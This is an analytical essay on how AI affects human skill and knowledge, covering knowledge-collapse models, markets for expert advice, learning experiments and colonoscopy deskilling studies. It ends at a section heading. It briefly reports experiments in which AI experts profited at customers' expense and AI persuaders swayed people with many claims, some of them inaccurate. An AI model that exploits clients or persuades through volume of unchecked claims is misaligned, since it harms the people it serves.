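A profession can keep its skilled people and still stop adding to shared knowledge. In 2024, Andrew Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" for a narrowing of knowledge. Language models tend to produce what is typical of their training material, so people who rely on them may seldom encounter unusual ideas. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) lists his argument among several accounts of how AI and human knowledge affect each other.

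Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use "knowledge collapse" to mean something more drastic, a state in which general knowledge disappears. Their model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision usually needs both. A doctor who has observed every symptom but doesn't understand the disease may be unable to treat it.

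People often solve their own problems and add to general knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug does so to fix her own system, but she also learns something about the software that would help others, and may post it on a public site such as Stack Overflow. In the model, she ignores this benefit to others when deciding how hard to work, because her own contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her. If AI fixes the bug for her, she has no reason to make that effort, so she doesn't write the public explanation either.

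In the simplest version of the model, where neither kind of knowledge is worth anything alone, a person's welfare is

U = G(X) × G(Y) − eᵏ/k

X is the accuracy of general knowledge and Y the accuracy of what the person knows about her own case. G converts accuracy into the probability that a guess falls close enough to the truth, so G(X) × G(Y) is the chance that her decision succeeds. The last term is the cost of her effort, e, and k determines how steeply that cost rises. Her knowledge of her own case is

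Y = y₀ + ue + τ

where y₀ is what she knows to begin with, u is how much she learns from a unit of effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about her case. General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + vNe) + d

X′ is next period's general knowledge, N is the number of people who pool what they learn, v is what a unit of effort adds to the pool, and d is how much the world changes in the meantime. New diseases appear and software gets updated, so knowledge goes out of date unless people keep learning. Suppose X is 4, which gives a 95 percent chance of being right, and d is 0.05. If nobody learns anything, X falls to 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3. If people's learning adds 1, X stays at 1/(0.20 + 0.05), or 4.

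Accurate AI advice reduces the reward for effort, so people make less effort and general knowledge falls. This reduces the reward further, because studying the details of a case is less useful without the general knowledge to understand it.

Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to a lower reward for effort. If a 1 percent drop in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 percent, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it reduces effort by more than 4 percent, there is a tipping point, and a society that starts with less general knowledge than this loses all of it. Once AI is accurate enough, even a society that starts far above the tipping point loses all of its general knowledge.

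### Why more accurate AI can make people worse off

In this example with made-up values, a 1 percent drop in the reward reduces effort by 5 percent. Each row gives the long-run outcome for one level of AI accuracy, which is the chance that a person who makes no effort judges her own case correctly.

| Own case, without effort | General knowledge | Decision succeeds | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 95% | 71% | 0.59 |
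| 68% | 91% | 69% | 0.64 |
| 78% | 71% | 56% | 0.56 |
| 89% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(The values are k = 1.2, y₀ = 0.5, u = 4, vN = 5.2 and d = 0.05, with τ at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.)

Moderately accurate AI makes people better off here because it saves them a lot of effort, even though their decisions succeed slightly less often. At 78 percent they are worse off than without AI. General knowledge collapses at about 79 percent, so a very small improvement in the AI could have a very large effect. In the last row the AI still gives excellent advice about each person's case, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it.

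Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how much people know to begin with, welfare always has a single peak of this kind. As AI gets more accurate, each further improvement helps less, because the advice is already good. It also does more damage, because general knowledge is most valuable when little of it is left. Each user still benefits from better AI at the moment she uses it, so nobody would choose to go without it.

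When effort is less responsive, welfare in the model no longer collapses suddenly, but it still peaks and then falls towards zero as AI accuracy increases without limit, because effort dwindles to nothing. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that popular summaries have turned a conditional result into a certainty. They are right that the result depends on its assumptions and that AI can help for a long time before it harms. But in their simplified version of the model, there may be no harmful range at all if effort responds weakly, whereas the original still has one.

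The model implies an unusual policy in which a regulator deliberately makes AI advice less accurate by adding random noise. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow AI up to the accuracy at which welfare peaks. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls that accuracy a "sweet spot" and adds that other ways of reducing people's reliance on AI may also work.

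Acemoglu and colleagues judge the policy by average welfare over an endless future, so temporary periods have no weight. People who fell ill during a ten-year ban on AI advice would not affect the result. Kallel and El Louadi also object that the cap is politically unrealistic. No company wants to make its product worse, accuracy is hard to define across thousands of tasks, and a country with the best AI would have little interest in an international limit. They think rules for single professions are more plausible, since several professions already restrict how their members give advice.

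### What the knowledge-collapse model leaves out

Everyone in the model lives for one period, has the same abilities and responds to the same incentives. In the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that real societies contain several generations at once, and that some older people devote themselves to passing on what they know. She borrows the idea from evolutionary anthropology, where Kristen Hawkes and others have argued that grandmothers past childbearing age helped children survive by providing for them. A retired surgeon who teaches isn't trying to solve cases herself, so AI that solves cases gives her no reason to stop teaching.

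Her objection changes the example a lot. If people like this add just 5 percent of what everyone added before AI, general knowledge in the last row of the table settles at 68 percent instead of 0, and decisions succeed 60 percent of the time. Welfare is 0.60, about the same as without AI, although this doesn't subtract anything for the older people's own effort. Acemoglu and colleagues get a similar result when they add AI systems that produce some general knowledge themselves, and Robbins points out that her grandmothers enter the equations in the same way.

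Robbins's objection is convincing for the next few decades but weaker after that, unless someone keeps training novices. Today's senior surgeons learned by operating, and a generation that never practised would have much less to pass on when it grew old. Robbins proposes permanent posts in which senior practitioners audit AI output and turn the errors they find into new standards and training material. These posts would preserve what experts know but would not by themselves create new experts.

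Kallel and El Louadi focus on what AI itself adds to general knowledge. In the basic model, AI advice adds nothing, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has given biologists a large public collection of new structures. AI can also help a busy doctor write up a difficult case, so less human effort produces more public knowledge. If these contributions are large enough, general knowledge may rise as AI improves.

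Acemoglu and colleagues accept this for fields where a computer can check the answer, such as games and formal proofs. They are more doubtful about fields where checking is slow or expensive, because models that learn from unchecked AI output may get worse. Baumann and Akçay (2026) build a separate model of that problem in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. In their model, AI trained on earlier AI output loses variety and accuracy while people continue to rely on it. As in *Slopworld*, the danger is greatest where mistakes take a long time to show. AI has since become much better at producing new mathematics, which makes a collapse of mathematical knowledge less likely but is little evidence about family medicine.

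Nobody has made the measurement the model requires of how strongly effort responds to better AI. A response of more than 4 to 1 is large, because a 10 percent drop in the reward for learning would then cut learning by over a third. Doctors, who must train for years to get a licence, probably respond less, and people choosing a pension may respond more. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI at different times and counting what they contribute in public. They warn that a fall in public contributions might only mean that people have moved their discussions to private channels, where researchers can't see them.

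Kallel and El Louadi also regard a decline in the quality of AI advice as the best test of Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, because AI draws on the same general knowledge. In the original equations, however, the accuracy of AI advice is fixed, and the advice becomes useless only because people can no longer apply it. Good AI advice would therefore not count against the model, which makes it harder to test than Kallel and El Louadi suggest.

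Both groups favour better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare, but once the pool is large, it must be multiplied by the same factor for each equal increase in the AI accuracy that a society can withstand. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing specialised local systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one subject.

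People have long made similar warnings, which is a reason for some doubt. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates fears that writing will make people forgetful and let them seem wise when they are not. People did memorise less, but they knew far more. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI may be different, because books store people's reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning for them.

### When buyers cannot recognise expertise

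Experts can lose their living if customers can't identify them, even when there are plenty of skilled people and general knowledge is good. Much medical, legal and financial advice is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. A client who loses a court case rarely knows whether a better lawyer would have won it, and a patient who recovers might have done so without the treatment.

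The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how good products can disappear from a market where sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults. Buyers who can't spot the lemons offer a price based on the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average gets worse and buyers offer even less. Unlike car buyers, buyers of a credence good may never find out how good their purchase was, so they can't learn from experience which sellers to avoid.

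Suppose expert work costs 60 to produce and is worth 100 to the buyer, while an AI-made imitation costs 5 and is worth 20. If q is the share of expert work on the market and buyers can't tell the two apart, they will pay up to

20 + 80q

| Share of expert work | Price | Expert's profit | Imitator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 24 | 79 |
| 50% | 60 | 0 | 55 |
| 30% | 44 | −16 | 39 |

Once experts' share drops below one half, the price no longer covers their costs, so they leave and only imitations remain. The gain from each sale, which is what the work is worth minus what it costs to produce, drops from 40 to 15. People keep buying because an imitation worth 20 is still better than nothing, and all of this can happen without anyone breaking the law. Experts can't solve the problem by charging more, because imitators can charge the same.

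AI makes this more likely by making imitation cheap. Writing a convincing legal brief used to require knowing a lot of law. If imitating one had cost 55, an imitator would have earned only 5 at a price of 60, whereas an imitator now earns 55 at that price.

However, the loss depends on the AI being mediocre. If an imitation were worth more than 45, its gain per sale would exceed the 40 that experts provide, and society would benefit from the switch. Because that comparison uses averages, AI advice that is usually better but occasionally disastrous could still count as an improvement, and buyers who can't judge quality would struggle to find out how often the disasters happen.

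The example also leaves out dishonesty by real experts, which has always been a problem with credence goods. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests this in experiments where people and language models act as experts. A customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and the expert knows which. Solving it is worth 10. One treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, and another costs 2 and solves only the small one. If experts always choose the right treatment, the average gain is 10 − 4, or 6. Selfish experts would always use the cheap treatment and charge 3 for it, which reduces the average gain to 5 − 2, or 3.

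People did better than this prediction because some experts were honest and customers trusted them. When language models played both expert and customer, and experts had no liability for bad results, they completed no deals. Human customers were mostly less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one, but AI experts still earned more, at the customers' expense. The AI experts in these experiments always diagnosed the problem correctly, so the results concern honesty and trust, not the incompetence in the imitation example.

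### What could keep experts in business

Markets for doctors and lawyers have survived for centuries even though patients and clients can't judge the work, so something must prevent the collapse in Akerlof's example, possibly reputation. A lawyer who expects to practise for thirty years has a reason to do good work, and Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved what customers received. But customers can only rate what they notice. A client may give her lawyer five stars for quick, friendly service when her will contains a serious error that her heirs find after her death.

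Liability works even if the customer can't judge quality in advance. Erlei calls it the only institution that reliably sustains markets for expert services, though courts enforce it imperfectly. In the example, an imitator saves 55 by skipping the expert work and causes a loss of 80. If the buyer can claim that 80, imitation is unprofitable only if courts catch more than 69 percent of cases. If they catch one case in ten, damages would have to exceed 550 to deter imitation. *Slopworld* begins with a government that has abolished nearly all such claims.

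Visible failures also help people tell experts from imitators. When a bridge collapses, everyone learns something about the engineer, and an opposing lawyer can check whether the cases cited in a court filing exist. Imitators are most likely to succeed in work where failures are slow to appear, rare or easy to blame on something else, such as preventive medicine or teaching small children.

AI could also help buyers tell expert work from imitations, even if its checks are imperfect. Suppose 40 percent of the work is expert. Without a checker, buyers would pay 52 and experts would leave. Now suppose an AI checker rejects 80 percent of imitations and 10 percent of expert work. Three-quarters of the work that passes is expert, so buyers will pay 80 for it. Experts sell nine pieces out of ten, so they earn an average of 72 for each piece they produce and stay in business.

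The advice of a checking AI is also a credence good. Buyers would need to know how often the checker is wrong, and only someone who can recognise expert work without it can find out. If the checker and the imitation come from the same model, the checker may miss the errors that the model made. Erlei mentions evidence that customers who diagnosed their own problem before visiting an expert got no better service. But customers in his own study did much better when experts used AI and had to reveal the goal they had given it, such as the best overall result rather than their own profit. The improvement disappeared when experts could hide this goal.

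A similar remedy could apply to AI products, since buyers often can't tell a good system from a bad one either. In the model in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), full disclosure of each system's quality solves the problem. But disclosure is hardest for services whose quality is difficult to measure, which are also the ones where buyers most need it.

### Whether AI could spread expertise instead

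The labour economist David Autor thinks AI could enable many more people to do expert work. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), he argues that earlier computers made information cheap to obtain and so increased the value of the few people trained to make decisions with it. AI can support the decisions themselves, which would let workers with less training take on some of the work of doctors, lawyers and software engineers.

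Autor's main example, the nurse practitioner, predates today's AI. Nurse practitioners in the United States are registered nurses with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Electronic medical records helped them make good decisions. Autor expects AI to help them and people in many other occupations do more.

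This would also make it harder for imitations to drive out expertise. Suppose a nurse with AI produces work worth 90 at a cost of 40. If she competes with the same imitations as before, she can stay in business until the share of good work falls below 29 percent, whereas the more expensive expert had to leave at 50 percent. The combined gain to buyers and sellers would also rise, from 40 per sale with the original experts to 50.

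Autor argues that people need basic training before AI can extend their abilities. An electrician can learn to install an unfamiliar fuse box from a video, but an amateur who tries it may start a fire if something looks different from the video. An untrained person carrying out a medical procedure with AI guidance would face a similar problem if something went wrong. Autor's optimistic argument therefore depends on people continuing to acquire skills that firms may have too little reason to maintain, according to the model by Singh and colleagues.

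Some of his evidence is now out of date. He thought AI would mainly advise people rather than replace them, partly because companies had spent heavily on driverless cars with little success. Singh and colleagues now cite Waymo's driverless taxis as an example of AI that replaces the driver and crashes less often than people do. If AI becomes reliable enough to do a whole job, a worker with some training may add little to what a good AI can do alone.

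Autor says his argument is a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast, and calls the alternative a "hellscape". If AI lets anyone do expert work without training, expertise stops being scarce, workers become interchangeable and most of the wealth goes to the owners of AI. Buyers might still get good work, so the experts' loss of income would not prove that quality had fallen.

The history of nurse practitioners suggests that which of these outcomes occurs won't depend on technology alone. Nurse practitioners needed new training programmes, a certification system and changes in the law, which they won despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Patients could tell from certification whom to trust, and because training was compulsory, no employer could save money by skipping it. Many jobs in programming, design and office work have no such requirements.

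## Experiments on how using AI affects skill and judgement

The models of lost skill and lost knowledge rest on the assumption that people who get answers from AI make less effort and learn less. Researchers can test this by giving AI to a randomly chosen group, taking it away, and comparing how well everyone does alone afterwards. In several such experiments, people who had used AI did worse than people who never had it. The size of the gap depended on whether the AI gave them answers or made them work.

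### A chatbot and a tutor in the same school

The most informative of these trials took place at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with one of two AI tools or with only their books and notes. The school had already assigned students to classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of the three conditions.

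In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. One tool, GPT Base, was an ordinary chat window for OpenAI's GPT-4. The other, GPT Tutor, used the same model, but teachers had given it correct solutions and common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints but not the answer.

| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
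|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The scores for the AI groups allow for differences such as students' earlier grades.)

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did only about as well in the exam as students who had practised with books.

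Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" GPT Base got the practice problems right only 51 percent of the time, so it might also have done harm by misleading students, but its errors of logic, the most common kind, lowered practice scores and had no clear further effect on exam scores. If Bastani and colleagues are right, better AI won't solve the problem, because a chatbot that never makes a mistake in school mathematics gives students even less reason to work through a problem themselves.

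### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn on the job can have the same difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

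The AI users scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15 percent of the maximum, although the paper gives 17 percent. They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the other programmers had run into and fixed more errors. People who check AI's code need this skill most. The result is unfavorable to the product of Tamkin's employer, Anthropic, which sells AI for programming.

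The software blogger Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The trial doesn't prove this. None of the participants lost a skill, because none of them knew Trio beforehand. The trial is evidence of never-skilling, but only for one library and about an hour of work.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or repair their code, and their average scores were below 40 percent. Another twelve asked it to explain things, and averaged 65 percent or more. Two programmers who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions to understand the result had the highest average score, 86 percent. These groups are small, and people chose how to use the AI, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better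 questions and learned more.

### Whether people give up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also stop trying once the AI is gone. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some had help from GPT-5, which already had the solutions. Those participants then lost access to the AI without warning, and everyone faced three more problems. Former AI users solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for the others, and skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues count a skipped problem as giving up.

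The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying from the AI. In total they dropped 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the AI group probably contained more weak students.

In the second experiment, participants first took a test without AI, and some were excluded based on that test. Former AI users then solved 71 percent of the problems and the others 77 percent, a smaller difference than in the first experiment. Former AI users skipped 10 percent and the others 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, former AI users answered 76 percent of the questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the others answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent.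 The evidence that people do worse after using AI is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they give up more often.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who don't struggle never find out what they can do. Lack of practice could also explain much of the drop in scores. In the second experiment, the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Both groups of AI users had done similarly well at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

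Measuring each effect in standard deviations makes the experiments easier to compare, because it expresses each difference relative to how much people's scores usually vary.

| What people learned or practised | Participants | Drop in later unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| New programming library | 52 | 0.74 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.42 |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 0.20 |
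| School mathematics with GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in three groups | 0.19 |

The average AI user would score below about 58 percent of the control group if the drop were 0.2 standard deviations, and below 77 percent if it were 0.74. The largest studies found the smallest effects. This may be partly because the tasks differ, but small studies also tend to overestimate effects, because only a big difference is statistically significant in a small sample. Shen and Tamkin expected this, and after a pilot with 20 people showed a drop of 1.7, they planned their main study around a drop half that size. For the effect of a single session, 0.2 is a better guess than 0.7.

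The most famous study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), deserves less weight than any of these. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. Less brain activity during the writing would also be weak evidence of lost skill, since people think less about long division while they use a calculator. The researchers later asked some ChatGPT users to write unaided, which is a better test, but only a fraction of the participants returned for that session.

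### Tutors that improved learning

AI can also teach better than a good class, at least for a lesson or two. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested 194 physics students at Harvard over two weeks. Each student learned one of two topics, surface tension or fluid flow, from an AI tutor and the other in a class where students solve problems together and the instructor gives feedback. They learned significantly more from the tutor, in less time. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), reported that students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, but the abstract of the published paper omits that figure.

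This is a tougher comparison than the one in Turkey, where the alternative was a book. The tutor also taught in much the same way as the class. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class, and it had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

Other trials had similar results, but they are less certain. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, and people without hints by 1.85 percent. The study found no significant difference between ChatGPT's hints and a human tutor's, but "equivalent" is too strong, because the study divided 274 people among 12 groups and could easily have missed a difference. A review of simulated surgery, *Artificial intelligence augmented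 tutoring vs expert instruction*, combined four studies with 268 participants. Expert raters gave slightly higher marks to trainees who had an AI tutor than to those with a human expert, but the reviewers rated their certainty as low.

Some systems keep a human teacher involved. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, reports that AI improved results in two randomised trials of live mathematics tutoring. In one, run by Google and Eedi Labs with 165 students aged 13 to 15, a human tutor approved or edited each of the AI's replies before the student saw it.

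### Why some designs help and others harm

The designs that help learners are those that leave them most of the thinking. The best evidence for this is the comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, which used the same model in the same school with the same exam. However, GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, because it withheld the answers and also had access to the correct ones. The finding about GPT Base's errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more, but a trial that changed one feature at a time would show whether it did.

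Better models don't seem to make much difference. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical review of many studies, found no significant difference in how much students learned with older and newer versions of ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) warns that general chatbots can harm critical thinking if students use them without such safeguards, though Microsoft sells AI to schools.

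A tutor that withholds answers only works if students can't get them elsewhere. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to stop students from opening other websites. At home, a student can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Most of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment asked for the answers directly, although they had nothing to gain from correct ones. The good results from tutors therefore show what AI could do for learning in a supervised classroom, but what happens at home may be closer to the bad results from chatbots.

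### Whether learners notice

Students might change their habits if they knew they were learning less. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had not. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

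Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged their own learning more realistically. Those who worked without AI reported more learning than the AI users and also scored higher on the quiz, so using AI doesn't inevitably lead to overconfidence. Experienced adults may judge their own learning better than teenagers do, or it may be easier to tell when one doesn't understand a piece of code.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

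It is harder to judge what someone else knows, especially about an unfamiliar subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again.

AI changed people's minds more than any group of humans did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. They had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, but AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2.

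Speed explains most of the advantage. The AI sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had returned after extra coaching. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had almost no sense of which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with the listener's impression that the persuader had made things up, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. A chatbot could therefore persuade people by making many claims,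 even if many of them were wrong.

Listeners had this weakness before AI, and AI doesn't have to exploit it. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But AI can fit more claims into one conversation, which makes them harder for a listener to check.

The effects mostly faded. Among people who rated the policies again, after a median of ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later. One conversation seems to do little lasting harm or good. The experiments did not test the different case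 of someone who consults the same chatbot every day.

This evidence bears only indirectly on the worry that buyers can't recognise expertise. Participants gave opinions on policy, where there is often no correct answer, and they did not have to choose an adviser. In a closer test, experts and lay people would grade the same legal advice, some from good lawyers and some from a mediocre AI, without knowing which was which. If lay people preferred advice that the experts rejected, imitators could drive out experts, as in the market for lemons.

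### From one lesson to a generation

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they describe them as evidence for gradual disempowerment. Participants skipped a few more fraction problems after a quarter of an hour with a chatbot, which doesn't show that people are losing influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would also hold if everyone stayed good at fractions, because it depends on nobody needing people's work.

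It is harder to work out how small losses add up. Suppose one lesson with a chatbot lowers a student's later score by 0.2 standard deviations. If every loss were permanent and they accumulated, 20 lessons would lower it by 4 standard deviations, and the average student would do worse than almost anyone who learned without AI, which is hardly believable. If each loss disappeared as soon as the student revised for her finals, 20 lessons would do no lasting damage. A trial that tests people a few minutes after they practise would give the same result in both cases.

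Some losses probably build on each other. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. But people also adapt. Students may learn to ask for hints, and schools may base more of their marks on supervised exams. The statistical review of higher education found no sign that effects varied with study length, though none of this research lasted nearly as long as a childhood.

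A trial also leaves the rest of society unchanged. The Turkish students had teachers who had learned mathematics without AI, and exams they took without AI counted towards their grades. A generation that grew up with AI might have neither. If employers stopped paying for what people can do without AI, students would have less reason to learn it. An experiment on a single class cannot include that change. Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on combining human and machine intelligence at Aarhus University, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight".

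Longer trials would help, but they need people willing to do without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and record people's screens, even though the task took only about an hour. In a ten-year trial, the control group might end up with only people who had never much wanted to use AI.

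## Field studies of skill and hiring where AI is in use

Field studies can follow real jobs for longer than the experiments did, but most lack random assignment, so other changes at the same time may explain their results.

### Doctors who look for growths in the bowel

The best-known field study of deskilling is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

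Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The clinics then used AI only on some days, so the same doctors still did part of their work without it. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI, or 22.4 percent. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

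All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had almost 28 years of experience. They are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. If this explanation is right, the doctors lost a habit of careful searching, which they could probably regain faster than a lost skill.

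The patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But they had no data on how long the doctors searched, and for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

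Chance may have contributed too. The clinic with the highest detection rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall, about 12 points, as one would expect if its autumn rate had been unusually high by chance. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the later unaided examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall.

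When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials may already have become less skilled. A simpler explanation fits the figure at least as well: the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

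In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths could pay more attention to examining the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do next. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular work with the AI off. Their advice is sensible, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors got better at anything else. In a reply printed with the letters, three of the Polish researchers said the study was meant to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

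Two other studies have since found no decline.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 | 4,712, half without AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days when it was off | Before they had it and after losing it | In rooms that didn't have it |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before and 27.2% after (experienced); 31.9% and 36.3% (inexperienced) | No decline over three years |

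The Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas. Neither change in the table is statistically significant. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the results don't come from rival teams. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

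The trial can't rule out deskilling, however. Its margin of error allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28 to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had about a year and a half of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

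*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve without AI, and the others stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that the Norwegians avoided a decline only because they had stopped using AI. But the improvement may reflect ordinary learning over the three years, and an editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

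Together, the three studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is unlikely, at least in the first few years. They provide little evidence about never-skilling, since even the least experienced Norwegians had done 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. A better test would follow new trainees, some of whom learned with AI from their first day, and compare their unaided work several years later.

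### Pilots and the generation after them

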